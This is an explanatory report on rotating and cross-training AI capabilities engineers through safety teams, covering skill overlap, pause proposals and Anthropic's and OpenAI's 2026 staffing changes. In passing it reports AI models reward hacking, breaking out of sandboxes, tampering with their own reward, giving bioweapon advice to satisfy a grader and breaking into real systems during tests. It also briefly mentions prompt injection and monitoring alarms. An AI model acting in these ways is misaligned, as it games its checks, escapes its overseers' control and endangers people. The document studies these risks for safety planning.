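# Rotating and cross-training capabilities staff through AI safety teams

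## What rotation and cross-training mean at an AI developer

In a rotation, a company that trains advanced AI models sends engineers who make the models more capable to work temporarily with a team that tries to prevent the models from doing harm. Cross-training, a broader term, means teaching those engineers to do safety work, whether or not they change teams. The main purpose of both is to let the company move many people into safety work quickly if it suddenly becomes urgent.

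A frontier AI developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, trains the most capable general-purpose models. Capabilities work is research and engineering meant to make models perform better, and safety work is research and engineering meant to prevent harm from them. How fast people can move between the two became a practical question in 2026, when Anthropic redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and later paused some of its model training for several weeks (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

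### What the teams do

Capabilities teams divide roughly by stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. According to Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)*, the engineers who run this stage debug everything from hardware errors to the behaviour of the training process, and may answer alarms in the evenings and at weekends during a launch.

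Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The model attempts a task inside an environment, which is a self-contained exercise with its own files, tools and rules. A program called a verifier scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Code RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026) advertises a role designing coding tasks and building the verifiers that determine what counts as good code. An engineer in this role might give the model a buggy program and reward it if its fix passes a set of hidden tests. Other engineers maintain the training systems. A representative project in Anthropic's *Research Engineer, RL Engineering* (2025) is to diagnose and fix training runs that slow down after some number of steps.

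On the safety side, alignment teams study whether a model does what its developers intend and how to train it so that it does. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists a project to train language models to subvert the company's safety techniques and see how well they succeed. Interpretability teams try to work out what computations a trained model performs. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability* mentions a pipeline that collects and shuffles petabytes of them.

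Evaluations teams test what a model can do and what it tends to do, usually before release. Anthropic added a deliberately misconfigured capture-the-flag task after its models broke into real systems during security tests. In capture-the-flag, the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. This task can't be solved within the rules, so the model must either stop or break them. Safeguards teams build defences around models that people already use. A typical task in Anthropic's *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* role is to train a classifier, partly on synthetic examples, to sort requests into harmful and harmless.

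Companies draw these lines differently. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* describes a single team, Preparedness, that both measures dangerous capabilities and keeps the safeguards against them on track. Some jobs also combine capabilities and safety work. Reward models learn from human feedback to score another model's answers, and the engineer in Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Reward Models Training* would work on both large-scale training systems and alignment research. Someone in that job may learn little from a rotation through an alignment team.

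### Which skills carry over

Job advertisements are weak evidence about skills. They show what managers ask for, which may differ from what the work needs, and Anthropic wrote most of the ones above. But the advertisements' descriptions of the overlap in skills are very similar.

Capabilities and safety teams both use distributed training, which splits one computation across many machines. The RL engineering and interpretability advertisements both list it, and the interpretability one adds profiling training code and spreading it over many GPUs. In 2024 Anthropic named engineering as a likely major bottleneck for interpretability research, and its first example was a distributed shuffle, a problem familiar to training-infrastructure engineers. Reinforcement learning is also a desired skill for alignment and safeguards roles, and the alignment team uses it to test debate, a technique in which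 models argue against each other. Teams can share experiment tooling too, since Anthropic has a Research Tools team that builds for both safety and capabilities research.

Familiarity with the company's codebase also matters. MATS Research, which prepares people for AI safety careers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found two separate tracks of technical safety work at frontier developers. Researchers explore new ideas, while implementers turn those ideas into production systems without making the model worse at everything else. Developers fill the implementation jobs largely from their own engineers, who already know the systems and production standards. MATS Research presents this as a synthesis of impressions and gives no counts, but it is better evidence than the advertisements because it concerns whom companies choose.

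Threat modelling carries over much less. A threat model describes who or what might cause harm, by what route and with what means. Safeguards engineers write threat models for AI agents, covering attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. An engineer who writes coding tasks has less need to think this way, because her tasks come with a specification that nobody is trying to defeat.

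Models in training sometimes earn the reward without doing the task, which engineers call reward hacking. Designing a test that a model cannot pass by cheating is a skill of its own. RL engineers already write tests, in the form of verifiers, but preventing the cheating seems to be hard. When Anthropic froze changes to its production RL environments for about a month in April 2026, it flagged over 10% of them for problems that ranged from reward hacking to broken tasks. It also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms. Lack of skill explains only part of this, because the company was also producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. Mistakes have different consequences when an engineer moves to a safety team, because a test that the model can cheat on gives a false assurance of safety rather than spoiling some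 training.

The hardest skill to pick up is probably judging whether a safety result generalises, meaning whether it still holds in situations that nobody tested. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that its monitors or reviewers had found to be hackable. In simulations the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox, the sealed-off computer it was supposed to stay in. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on making bioweapons in order to satisfy a grader. An engineer who thought of cheating on a coding task as a local bug would not have predicted this behaviour. Specialists also make the opposite error of trusting good behaviour in a test. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its models later showed. "Teaching Claude Why" (Claude is the company's model), a study on Anthropic's *Alignment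 Science Blog*, examines how far safety training generalises.

MATS Research's interviewees said a related ability, research taste, was among the scarcest. They meant the ability to choose promising directions, scope projects and set priorities without constant guidance. An RL engineer moving into safety implementation would therefore start with most of what she needs, but if she moved into safety research, she would have the technical skills and lack much of the judgement.

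### Six ways to move an engineer

Suppose this engineer works on a code RL team, and the company wants her to be able to help with evaluations. The time periods below are only examples.

*Rotation* is a planned, temporary and repeated posting to another team. For example, a capabilities staff member spends three months with the evaluations team every second year and then goes back to her old job. The evaluations team is her *host team*, meaning it receives and supervises her. When she leaves, a colleague takes her place.

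*Cross-training* means that a member of the capabilities staff learns the evaluations team's work as well as her own. She could learn it on a posting to that team, so rotation is one method of cross-training. She could also stay in her current job, take a course in the team's methods and spend a day a week reviewing its tests.

In a *secondment*, the company lends a staff member to another team to meet an immediate need, though she may also learn a good deal. For example, an evaluations team preparing for a release may need someone who understands RL environments. She joins for six weeks, solves the problem and returns to her own team, with no second visit planned.

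A *permanent transfer* moves her from the RL team to safety work. Safety work gains a full-time engineer immediately, and the RL team has to replace her, but the transfer does nothing to prepare her former colleagues.

In a *redeployment*, the company stops a large part of its capabilities work and moves many of its capabilities staff to different jobs within days or weeks. Some may never have spoken to anyone on the team they join. Rotation and cross-training might prepare them for this.

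A *pause role* is a safety project or team that a company assigns in advance to a capabilities staff member, who would join it if capabilities work stopped. So far it is a proposal. The assignment alone gives her no training, but she knows where to report and the host team knows whom to expect. A company could add cross-training so that she practises the job she would be given.

Reorganising the safety teams is also different from rotation and cross-training, because a company can merge the teams, split them or put them under new managers without any capabilities engineer learning a safety skill.

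Companies and reporters use these words loosely. Anthropic wrote that it had "temporarily reassigned" part of the company in 2026 and that researchers "rotated out of" pretraining or RL. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* used "seconding" for the 150 product engineers. By the definitions above, this was a redeployment, because many people moved at once to deal with one problem. They were to return once their teams met set criteria, but a rotation also requires the posting to repeat.

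### The claim behind rotation

The case for rotation is that the time capabilities engineers spend on safety work now will shorten their onboarding time later by enough to justify the output lost in the meantime. Onboarding time here means the weeks between joining a team and doing useful work without close supervision.

A hypothetical example shows why the second half of the claim matters. Suppose the engineer spends twelve weeks with the evaluations team, and this would later cut her onboarding from eight weeks to three. The company has used twelve weeks to save five, and it saves those five only if she is ever redeployed. The rotation can still be worthwhile if she did useful safety work during the twelve weeks, or if a week saved in an emergency is worth several ordinary ones.

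Rotation might also have benefits unrelated to speed. The engineer could return to her RL team and write environments that are harder to cheat in, which would matter because Anthropic considers defective environments a disproportionately large cause of misaligned behaviour. Knowledge of the risks would spread beyond the safety teams. Some engineers might stay longer at a company that lets them try other work, though others might prefer the host team and never return to their old one. These benefits need to be counted separately from readiness, because they can occur without any gain in it. For example, a two-week visit could improve someone's habits but leave her unable to run an evaluation alone.

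Whether the claim about speed holds depends on the answers to four questions.

1. **Does prior exposure shorten onboarding?** The right comparison is with an equally good engineer from the same company who never had a posting. Both already know the codebase and the training systems, so a posting can save only the time that goes on learning the rest. The more the two kinds of work have in common, the less rotation has to offer.

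2. **Does the skill last?** Skill fade is the loss of a trained skill while it is not in use. In this field the work itself also changes. Anthropic's alignment team released Petri, a tool that uses AI agents to test other models, in October 2025, followed it with another automated testing tool, Bloom, in December, and brought out a second version of Petri in January 2026. An engineer could remember her posting perfectly and find that her host team had since replaced the tools she learned.

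3. **Can host teams absorb visitors?** MATS Research's interviewees described a shortage of senior people who can supervise, each of whom can mentor only a few juniors before the quality drops. They had newcomers from outside in mind, and an experienced colleague needs less help with the company's systems. She still needs someone to tell her whether her threat model is any good. Rotation would at least spread that load over years, where an unprepared redeployment would put all of it on the same few supervisors in one month.

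4. **What output is lost?** The home team loses the engineer's work and some of what only she knows. Anthropic tells applicants for its pretraining team that the institutional knowledge they build "can't be easily transferred", which is a selling point for a recruit and a warning for anyone who plans to lend that recruit out. The company advertises both of its RL engineering roles at $500,000 to $850,000 a year, a rough sign of how much it thinks the work is worth. The host team pays as well, in hours that its senior staff would otherwise have spent on their own research.

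## Proposals to prepare capabilities staff for safety work, and the objections

Written arguments for preparing capabilities staff for safety work come mainly from two discussions on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post. Both concern a pause, in which a company stops making its models more capable because continuing has become too dangerous. Participants asked what capabilities staff would do then. They suggested early planning, standby assignments and a larger permanent safety effort, none of which is a rotation. Proposals to slow AI development by law or treaty raise the same question, but they mostly deal with computing power.

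### Why plan for a pause

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a LessWrong post from the months after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, is mainly about keeping staff at frontier AI developers, which it calls "AGI labs". It argues that the engineers who train frontier models would lose most from a pause. They tend to have high status and long service, so they could organise their colleagues against it, and the post predicts a backlash as large as the one over Altman's firing. If they left for a company that had not paused, their knowledge would speed up its work, and it might reach dangerous capabilities itself. A company that expected the backlash and the departures would have a strong incentive never to pause.

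The post recommends that companies warn staff early about a possible pause, perhaps by running an internal prediction market on whether one will happen within some period. It also recommends keeping an up-to-date restructuring plan so that few people are left without a role, offering paid leave to those who are unhappy, and agreeing with competitors to pause together. A commenter added that companies should pay staff mainly in money that keeps its value, because a share of future profits would be worth much less once capabilities work stopped.

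The post's author admitted to knowing almost nothing about how these companies run internally, and assumed they had no plans for a pause. One commenter pointed out that Anthropic had committed to planning for one, in a policy it later rewrote. The size of the backlash is also uncertain. In July 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reported that 1,224 employees of frontier developers had signed a call for the ability to pace AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it. A pause might therefore meet less resistance than the post predicts, although signing a letter is easier than giving up a job, and the total doesn't show how many signatories train models.

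Of these remedies, only the restructuring plan covers the work people would do during a pause, and it is meant to keep them from leaving. An engineer guaranteed a place on an evaluations team may well stay at the company but be of little use to the team.

### Pause roles and reorganisations

Another commenter thought the best remedy was to be ready to switch everyone to safety work, because the work would go faster and the pause could end sooner. This would take planning well in advance. A second participant doubted that a large company could change what most of its people do within days or weeks. Many companies did so at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, but they would have lost much of their profit otherwise. A company that was unsure whether to pause would find it harder to rally its staff. This participant suggested giving every employee a pause role.

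The next reply was more optimistic, arguing that software companies often move people between very different teams, sometimes a large part of the company at once. Support staff would barely change jobs, since running servers and collecting and cleaning data depend little on what the servers and data are used for. The biggest change would be for a relatively small number of researchers, and the good ones probably already have ideas for safety projects.

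The objection that capabilities staff need no preparation is convincing for the people who run servers, because capabilities and safety teams share so much infrastructure. It is less convincing for those who produce training data, because defective environments can teach a model to misbehave. The people who build these environments need to know what the data is for and how a model might exploit it. Researchers may well have ideas, but many would lack the research taste to choose among them. Frequent reorganisations show that people can change teams quickly, but not that they soon become useful in the new team.

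Still, the reply supports a smaller programme. If most support staff could switch with little preparation, a company would need to rotate only its researchers and the engineers who build training environments.

One commenter argued that safety work could gradually absorb the rest of a company's people and resources if it already took up dozens of percent of them. The commenter thought this would probably fail at a company with a tiny safety effort, which would be unlikely to pause in the first place. The commenter was impressed by OpenAI's promise to devote 20% of its resources to safety. However, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes the 2023 pledge as 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured to date, spread over four years. A company could keep that promise in full and still have too few safety staff to supervise newcomers.

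### From 2% to 50%

The second LessWrong discussion was about what an AI developer would have to do to deserve an endorsement. One commenter there put numbers on the absorption problem. During a pause, the company should be able to spend more than half its computing power on safety and move more than half of its capabilities researchers to meaningful safety projects. As it got close to its own criteria for pausing, it should raise safety to over 10% of its effort and plan for the pause every day. The argument seems to be this:

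1. A pause will probably be short, and it achieves little unless the company makes progress on safety or governance while it lasts.
2. To make enough progress, the company must put about half its effort into safety.
3. If it goes straight from 2% to 50%, it will waste much of that effort.
4. If it starts from 10%, it will waste less.
5. So it should reach 10% before the pause.

The commenter offered no data for the third and fourth steps, but simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and engineers and wants 500 of them on safety work.

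| Safety staff before the pause | Newcomers needed | Newcomers per existing member |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (2%) | 480 | 24 |
| 50 (5%) | 450 | 9 |
| 100 (10%) | 400 | 4 |
| 200 (20%) | 300 | 1.5 |

If the safety share rises from *s* to *t*, each existing member has to absorb *t*/*s* − 1 newcomers. For a target of 50%, raising the starting share from 2% to 10% reduces that number from 24 to 4, while doubling the starting share to 20% only reduces it from 4 to 1.5. The load on each supervisor is heavier than this, because only some of the existing staff can supervise. Still, four newcomers each might be possible for a few months, whereas 24 is clearly unworkable if they need any real guidance.

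Participants disputed the first two steps as well. One thought that a pause should give the whole world time to decide what to do about AI, and that other organisations could do the safety research once they had access to current models. On that view, the company doesn't need to move half its researchers. The original commenter asked how everyone could get the latest models for safety research without also using them for capabilities research, and thought that researchers need the newest models to check their results. For example, if a safety method has a 25% chance of failing with each new generation of models, research that nobody checks on the newest generation loses a quarter of its expected value.

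The same commenter expected AI to do most of the research unless the pause came soon, which weakens the second step. The employees' letter also reports that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they are right, half the computing power might matter much more than half the staff, who would spend more time judging the quality of the AI's research. A posting that taught an engineer to run this year's testing tool would then be worth little, but one that improved her judgement might be worth more than it is today.

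Even if every step holds, the argument supports a bigger safety effort, which a company could build by hiring. Rotation works much better as an addition to a sizeable safety team than as a substitute for one. Suppose the company with 20 safety staff adds 80 visitors from capabilities teams, each for three months. It reaches 10%, and 320 people a year gain some experience of safety work, but each permanent member always has four visitors, a load that a company starting from 10% would face only in an emergency. If the company instead has 100 permanent safety staff and adds 20 visitors, there is one visitor for every five permanent members, and 80 people pass through in a year. After three years, up to 240 people would have had a posting, which is more than half of the 400 newcomers the company would need, provided they stayed and remembered what they had learned.

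### What plans for slowing down imply about staff

The best-known recent plan for slowing AI is the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. In it, the United States and China cooperate to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists the main measures as slower research, more transparency from AI companies, and spreading power across more companies and countries. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the world spends a decade cautiously solving alignment.

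The announcement of Plan A doesn't discuss moving staff, but the plan depends on somebody doing the alignment research. A commenter who defended it explained that its authors expect the treaty to collapse eventually, and so favour slowing down only as far as this lets alignment research outpace general AI research. That implies a need for many more alignment researchers but much less need to train them beforehand, because a company that has ten years can train people after the slowdown begins, and saving a few months of onboarding would make little difference.

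Advance preparation matters more if the pause is short. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the United States slow its own companies before any international agreement, partly through requirements on how they allocate computing power. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which compares several such rules, cites an estimate that if the leading country stopped advancing, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up. An eight-week onboarding would take up 15% of that year, and a three-week one about 6%.

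One of the rules that paper compares is a pause that moves all the computing power used for capability research to safety research. Gan's model assumes a reference company that puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Under the pause rule, the safety share would immediately rise elevenfold, from 5% to 55%, much like the jump the LessWrong commenter warned about.

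These models include computing power but no staff, so they can't show how much of that jump would be wasted. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the knowledge gained from a month of safety research depend on how capable the AI models are, but not on how experienced the researchers are. The paper also divides the danger into step hazard, which comes from making AI models more capable and stops during a pause, and state hazard, which comes from running existing models and continues during a pause, falling as safety knowledge grows. If several hundred newcomers spent the first two months learning their jobs, knowledge would grow more slowly than in the paper's model, and the company's state hazard would stay higher for longer.

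Gan also gives a reason to start early. Safety knowledge reduces every later hazard, so a company that gains it sooner is protected against more of them. In the paper's main scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research, with more of it early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The 75% is a judgement borrowed from the AI Futures Project, so the size of the effect means little outside the scenario. But the reasoning also applies to staff. If visiting engineers do useful safety work during their postings, that work is worth more now than it would be during a later pause.

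A rotation takes effort from capabilities research rather than from work for customers, a case Gan treats separately. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs the state hazard at each level and delays benefits to customers. So the output a company loses through rotation is not purely a loss for everyone else.

Other policy texts describe a pause without saying what staff would do during it. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that all frontier developers stop certain research and development when evaluations discover sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This would help keep staff from leaving, since no rival would be continuing the same work. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, finds that three companies' policies set conditions for halting development if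 safeguards prove insufficient. A company that takes such a condition seriously has to expect that its capabilities staff may one day need other work. That is a reason to prepare them, but neither text proposes doing so through rotation.

### Objections and replies

The participant who suggested pause roles also thought detailed planning would be hard, because the work needed would probably depend on what caused the pause. Anthropic's redeployment in 2026 supports this. It required security, reliability and privacy work, so an engineer who had spent three months in interpretability would have trained in the wrong area.

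A company could reply by giving people more than one pause role. An engineer might join a security team if a model had broken into outside systems, or an alignment team if it had deceived its developers. This makes the plan more flexible, but people get less training for each role. A better reply may be to favour evaluations when choosing where to send people, because whatever caused the pause, someone will have to test whether the problem has gone before capabilities work resumes. The objection is therefore much stronger against postings to specialised research teams than against postings to evaluations.

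**People from a scaling culture may do poor safety research.** In the second LessWrong discussion, a critic argued that when a frontier developer pauses, its staff will still have more momentum towards building advanced AI than anyone else, because they will have created a culture of making models bigger, will be attached to the project, and could become extremely rich and powerful by continuing. The critic concluded that such a company is a worse place for safety research than many others, and that many of its staff should move to better-suited organisations after a pause.

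Others replied that these people would be the best placed in the world to make progress, since they have the talent, a few months' head start with the most capable models, and confidential information that may matter. They also would not simply retire when the pause began.

Both sides have a point. A three-month posting can teach an engineer how to test for deception, but it doesn't change her financial stake in the company. Bias from that stake would do the most harm when she decides what to study, or whether a result is good enough to resume training. It would do less harm when she builds the pipeline for an experiment that someone else designed. So a company could use former capabilities staff mainly as implementers and leave the final judgements to people whose pay doesn't depend on the answer.

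That arrangement needs some separation between the two sides of the company. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety teams would take over as head of safety. Combining the two jobs probably makes it easier to move engineers between the teams. It also gives the person who decides whether a model is safe enough a direct interest in releasing it.

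Capabilities staff who rotate through safety teams may carry safety methods back into capabilities work. An engineer who has learned how models cheat on tests will write better verifiers when she returns to her RL team. Better verifiers make training more effective, so the models may improve faster. A commenter in the pause-role discussion thought that many safety improvements boost capabilities in this way. In Gan's model, committing to a fixed safety share before anyone knows how productive safety research will be does little harm, unless safety work also advances capability.

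But this transfer of knowledge could also be a benefit of rotation. Better verifiers make models both better behaved and more capable, and the company can't easily get one effect without the other. Much of this knowledge would spread anyway among people who share a codebase, so only the additional spread counts against rotation. A company could also show visitors only what they need, such as how models exploit tests, and withhold an interpretability result whose main use would be to make training cheaper.

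During the pause, redeployed researchers might also carry on with capabilities research and describe it as safety work. Gan notes that outsiders can tell whether computing power is being used for training or for serving customers, but find it harder to distinguish safety research from capability research. Mislabelling the work is easy if researchers choose their own safety projects, as the optimistic reply about reorganisations suggests, and harder if they have a pause role on an existing safety team, because the host team would see what they were doing.

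**The programme may serve mainly to manage the company's reputation.** A commenter in *should safety researchers quit frontier labs*, another LessWrong discussion, claimed that people working on safety at OpenAI are at best powerless to reduce the risk of human extinction. If permanent safety staff have so little power, a visitor on a three-month posting will have less, and the company can still advertise that hundreds of its engineers have worked on safety. More broadly, *why would ai companies use human level ai to do alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds little reason to believe that real companies will push capabilities now and switch to safety at the critical time. It argues that a company that intends to put safety first later should prove it by doing so now.

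Defenders of safety jobs at these companies reply that isolating capabilities researchers would be worse, and that the researchers will take AI risks more seriously if they eat lunch every day with someone who worries about those risks. This is plausible, but sharing lunch takes much less staff time than a rotation.

A better reply is that rotation is one way to supply the proof requested in the post. The LessWrong commenter who wanted 10% on safety before a pause made a similar point, that concrete plans make a promise to pause more believable. But the plans have to involve some sacrifice, because a company can assign pause roles in an afternoon and never mention them again. A programme that takes good engineers off a training run for three months is harder to fake, especially if the company keeps sending them when a launch is late.

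## What frontier AI developers have done with their staff

No frontier AI developer appears to have publicly described rotating capabilities staff through its safety teams. The closest thing to one was Anthropic's redeployment in 2026, when about 150 product engineers and an undisclosed number of researchers moved from their usual work, mostly to security. OpenAI reorganised its safety teams several times that year, but the changes mainly affected people already working on safety. Both companies also paused some training, which provides early evidence of what happens to capabilities staff when part of their work stops.

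### Anthropic's redeployment

Anthropic disclosed the move on 31 August 2026, in a post about incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic dated the security effort to early April, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the product engineers began moving that month, almost four months before Anthropic reported the first of the incidents on 30 July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* covered the reassignments and the August training pauses together and gave no date for either, which can make the incidents look like the cause of the move.

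Anthropic's security team started the effort because it thought the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The company's new model, Mythos, was capable enough that well-resourced attackers might try to steal it. Employees were running autonomous AI agents on a scale that the existing access controls weren't built for, and new infrastructure was appearing faster than a fixed-size security team could protect it. Anthropic therefore put hardening its defences ahead of other work, including research where necessary.

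Besides the product engineers, some researchers left pretraining or RL for safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

Most of the results that Anthropic lists are conventional security engineering:

- Fewer people and programs have permanent access to customer data or to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
- Computing clusters block outgoing network traffic by default.
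- Internal services have to verify each other's identity before they communicate.
- Engineers retired old infrastructure and shared services, and tightened the isolated environments in which workloads run.
- Unexpected behaviour on the company's machines shows up as it happens.

Anthropic doesn't separate the borrowed engineers' contribution from the security team's own, but very little on the list is alignment work. An engineer who has built an internal service can probably make it check who is calling without learning much about how models misbehave. The redeployment is good evidence that a frontier developer can move a large group of engineers at short notice and get useful security work done, but much weaker evidence that an RL engineer could be useful on an alignment team.

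Most teams had met their exit criteria by early summer. Anthropic hasn't published the criteria. Because they applied to teams, they probably measured whether systems were secure, so an engineer could have gone back after finishing one narrow task. If all 150 product engineers stayed from early April to early summer, perhaps ten weeks, the company used about 1,500 weeks of engineering time, the equivalent of 125 twelve-week postings.

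Anthropic doesn't mention training the people who moved. It may have done so, although a company listing its security improvements would have had little reason to leave out a course. If the engineers did start without preparation, that counts slightly against the case for rotation, because they got the work done anyway. The evidence is weak because the tasks were close to their normal jobs, and nobody knows how much faster trained people would have finished.

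Anthropic also hasn't said how many security staff received the newcomers, or how long the newcomers took to become useful. If its managers tracked this, the company may have the best data on onboarding time for this kind of move.

The researchers' move is closer to what supporters of rotation want, since pretraining and RL are capabilities work. Anthropic disclosed the least about this move, and did not say how many researchers were involved, how long they stayed or what they worked on. They may have been part of the redeployment or on a handful of secondments, but a rotation would require a second group, and Anthropic mentions none.

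Anthropic also acknowledged that the effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The three incidents it reported in July happened in an outside organisation's test environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. Managers redeploy people to where they expect trouble, and in April they expected attackers to go after the model weights. This gives some support to sending visitors to evaluations teams in ordinary times, when staff aren't being assigned in response to an emergency. But it isn't clear that visitors would have caught the mistake, because Anthropic's permanent evaluations staff didn't.

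### Safety work without changing teams

Capabilities staff at Anthropic also did safety-related work in their own jobs. During the month-long freeze on RL environments in April, the company's environment quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the underlying software, while the engineers who owned environments tested and fixed the ones they had built. Rewards and environments then had to follow an agreed specification, and every repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could enter another training run.

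This resembles cross-training, although Anthropic doesn't call it that and doesn't describe any instruction. An engineer who has to find out how a model could cheat in her own environment practises a skill that evaluations teams need. If the reviewers reject her fix, she learns that she missed something. She doesn't have to join a host team or be introduced to the code, and her feedback comes from a review process that the company needs anyway.

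This approach has limits as a way to prepare people. An engineer sees the flaws in her own environments but may learn nothing about whether a model that cheats there will misbehave elsewhere. She also has a reason to want her environment back in use, so someone else has to certify it. The freeze was expensive, but the company paid for it to improve its training, so any skill its engineers gained came at no extra cost.

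The arrangement has partly continued. Anthropic's alignment training and RL teams now work together to improve environments, and the company expects its monitoring staff to work more with environment owners so that fewer real problems are mistaken for false alarms.

OpenAI has given its researchers a different safety duty. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company described a monitoring system that watches its most capable models during training and testing. When the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. (Nolan described this pause as automatic, but in OpenAI's account people have to make it happen.)

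A researcher on call for these alarms regularly has to decide whether a model is misbehaving, which takes perhaps a few hours a month. That might keep some knowledge fresh between longer periods of training. OpenAI doesn't report how often the alarms occur, or whether researchers are taught to judge them. Judging an alarm is much easier than designing an evaluation, so on-call duty could support a rotation but wouldn't replace one.

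### From a pause commitment to a safety roadmap

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the 2023 document that tied its development of stronger models to safety measures, committed the company to managing its plans and finances so that it could pause training if necessary. During the pause, it would work on the security and other measures needed to continue safely. The policy didn't specify which employees would do this work or how they would learn it. The October 2024 version added procedures for incidents, including a pause in training, and exercises to test those procedures. An exercise could have shown whether capabilities staff knew which work to move to, but Anthropic hasn't published such a result.

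The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that it had dropped its pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. About six weeks later, it began the security effort that took 150 engineers off their products. The company evidently didn't need a written commitment to pause to carry out a large redeployment, though such a commitment might have led it to prepare better for one.

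The new policy relies partly on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with deadlines. Anthropic hopes that publishing the goals will force departments to coordinate, since many of them need large efforts by people who report to different managers. Staffing would seem to fit there. However, the version of 19 October 2026 has no goal for the number of people in safety work, for rotation or for training capabilities staff. The goals that have deadlines are:

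| Goal | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Proposal on placing independent evaluators inside AI companies | 15 December 2026 |
| Investigation of some cyberattacks with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 |
| Central records of all critical AI development, analysed by AI | 1 January 2027 |
| Policy options for controlling the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 |
| A strong majority of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 |

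There is currently no dated goal for alignment. Anthropic retired the last one in October while it considered which goals would help most.

Two of the goals would increase the company's capacity for safety work by automating it. A third, now complete, was to build an automated system for red-teaming (attacking one's own defences to find weaknesses). Anthropic compared the system with outside participants in its bug bounties, which pay people who find ways past its biological weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. An engineer whose posting consisted of looking for weaknesses by hand would have learned a job that is being automated. If other safety work is automated in the same way, the company will need fewer people to run tests and more to decide what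 to test and whether to trust the results.

The April redeployment may have delayed other safety work. According to the roadmap's history, on 5 May Anthropic postponed the first phase of its "moonshot" security research from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted the resources for the general security improvements. Anthropic doesn't say there whether those resources were people, but the delay shows that the push for security competed for resources with other safety projects as well as with new products. A company that redeploys its capabilities staff will probably interrupt its safety staff too.

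Anthropic removes some material from the public roadmap, mainly intellectual property and details that would help attackers, but all full-time employees can read the complete version. Neither reason for removal is likely to apply to a staff rotation, so the absence of one from the public version is some evidence that the company has no such goal. The absence is weaker evidence about small programmes, which wouldn't need a company-wide goal.

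### OpenAI's reorganisations

Most of OpenAI's publicly reported staff changes have moved safety staff to other work or closer to the teams that build models, rather than moving capabilities staff into safety teams. The clearest figure comes from the Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI created in September 2024 to promote its stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had broken up the team and transferred its seven employees. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist. These were permanent transfers caused by a reorganisation. They provide little evidence about technical safety work, because promoting a mission is different from testing models.

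*Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports an earlier case, in which Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, OpenAI's head of Preparedness, left that role to become what he called an "intern" on a team building healthcare applications. He said he had been a manager for many years and wanted to build things again. The move took him out of safety work, though perhaps not completely, since a spokesperson expected him to stay involved in preparedness in some way. As the word "intern" suggests, a senior person who changes fields may start close to the bottom. A senior RL researcher visiting an alignment team might find this uncomfortable, and her hosts might hesitate to correct her.

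In July 2026 OpenAI combined the leadership of research and safety. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Johannes Heidecke, who had led the safety systems organisation since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily. Stan counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

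A dispute followed in August over whether OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, and *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) repeated the claim. OpenAI denied it. A spokesperson told Constantin, for *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), that the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

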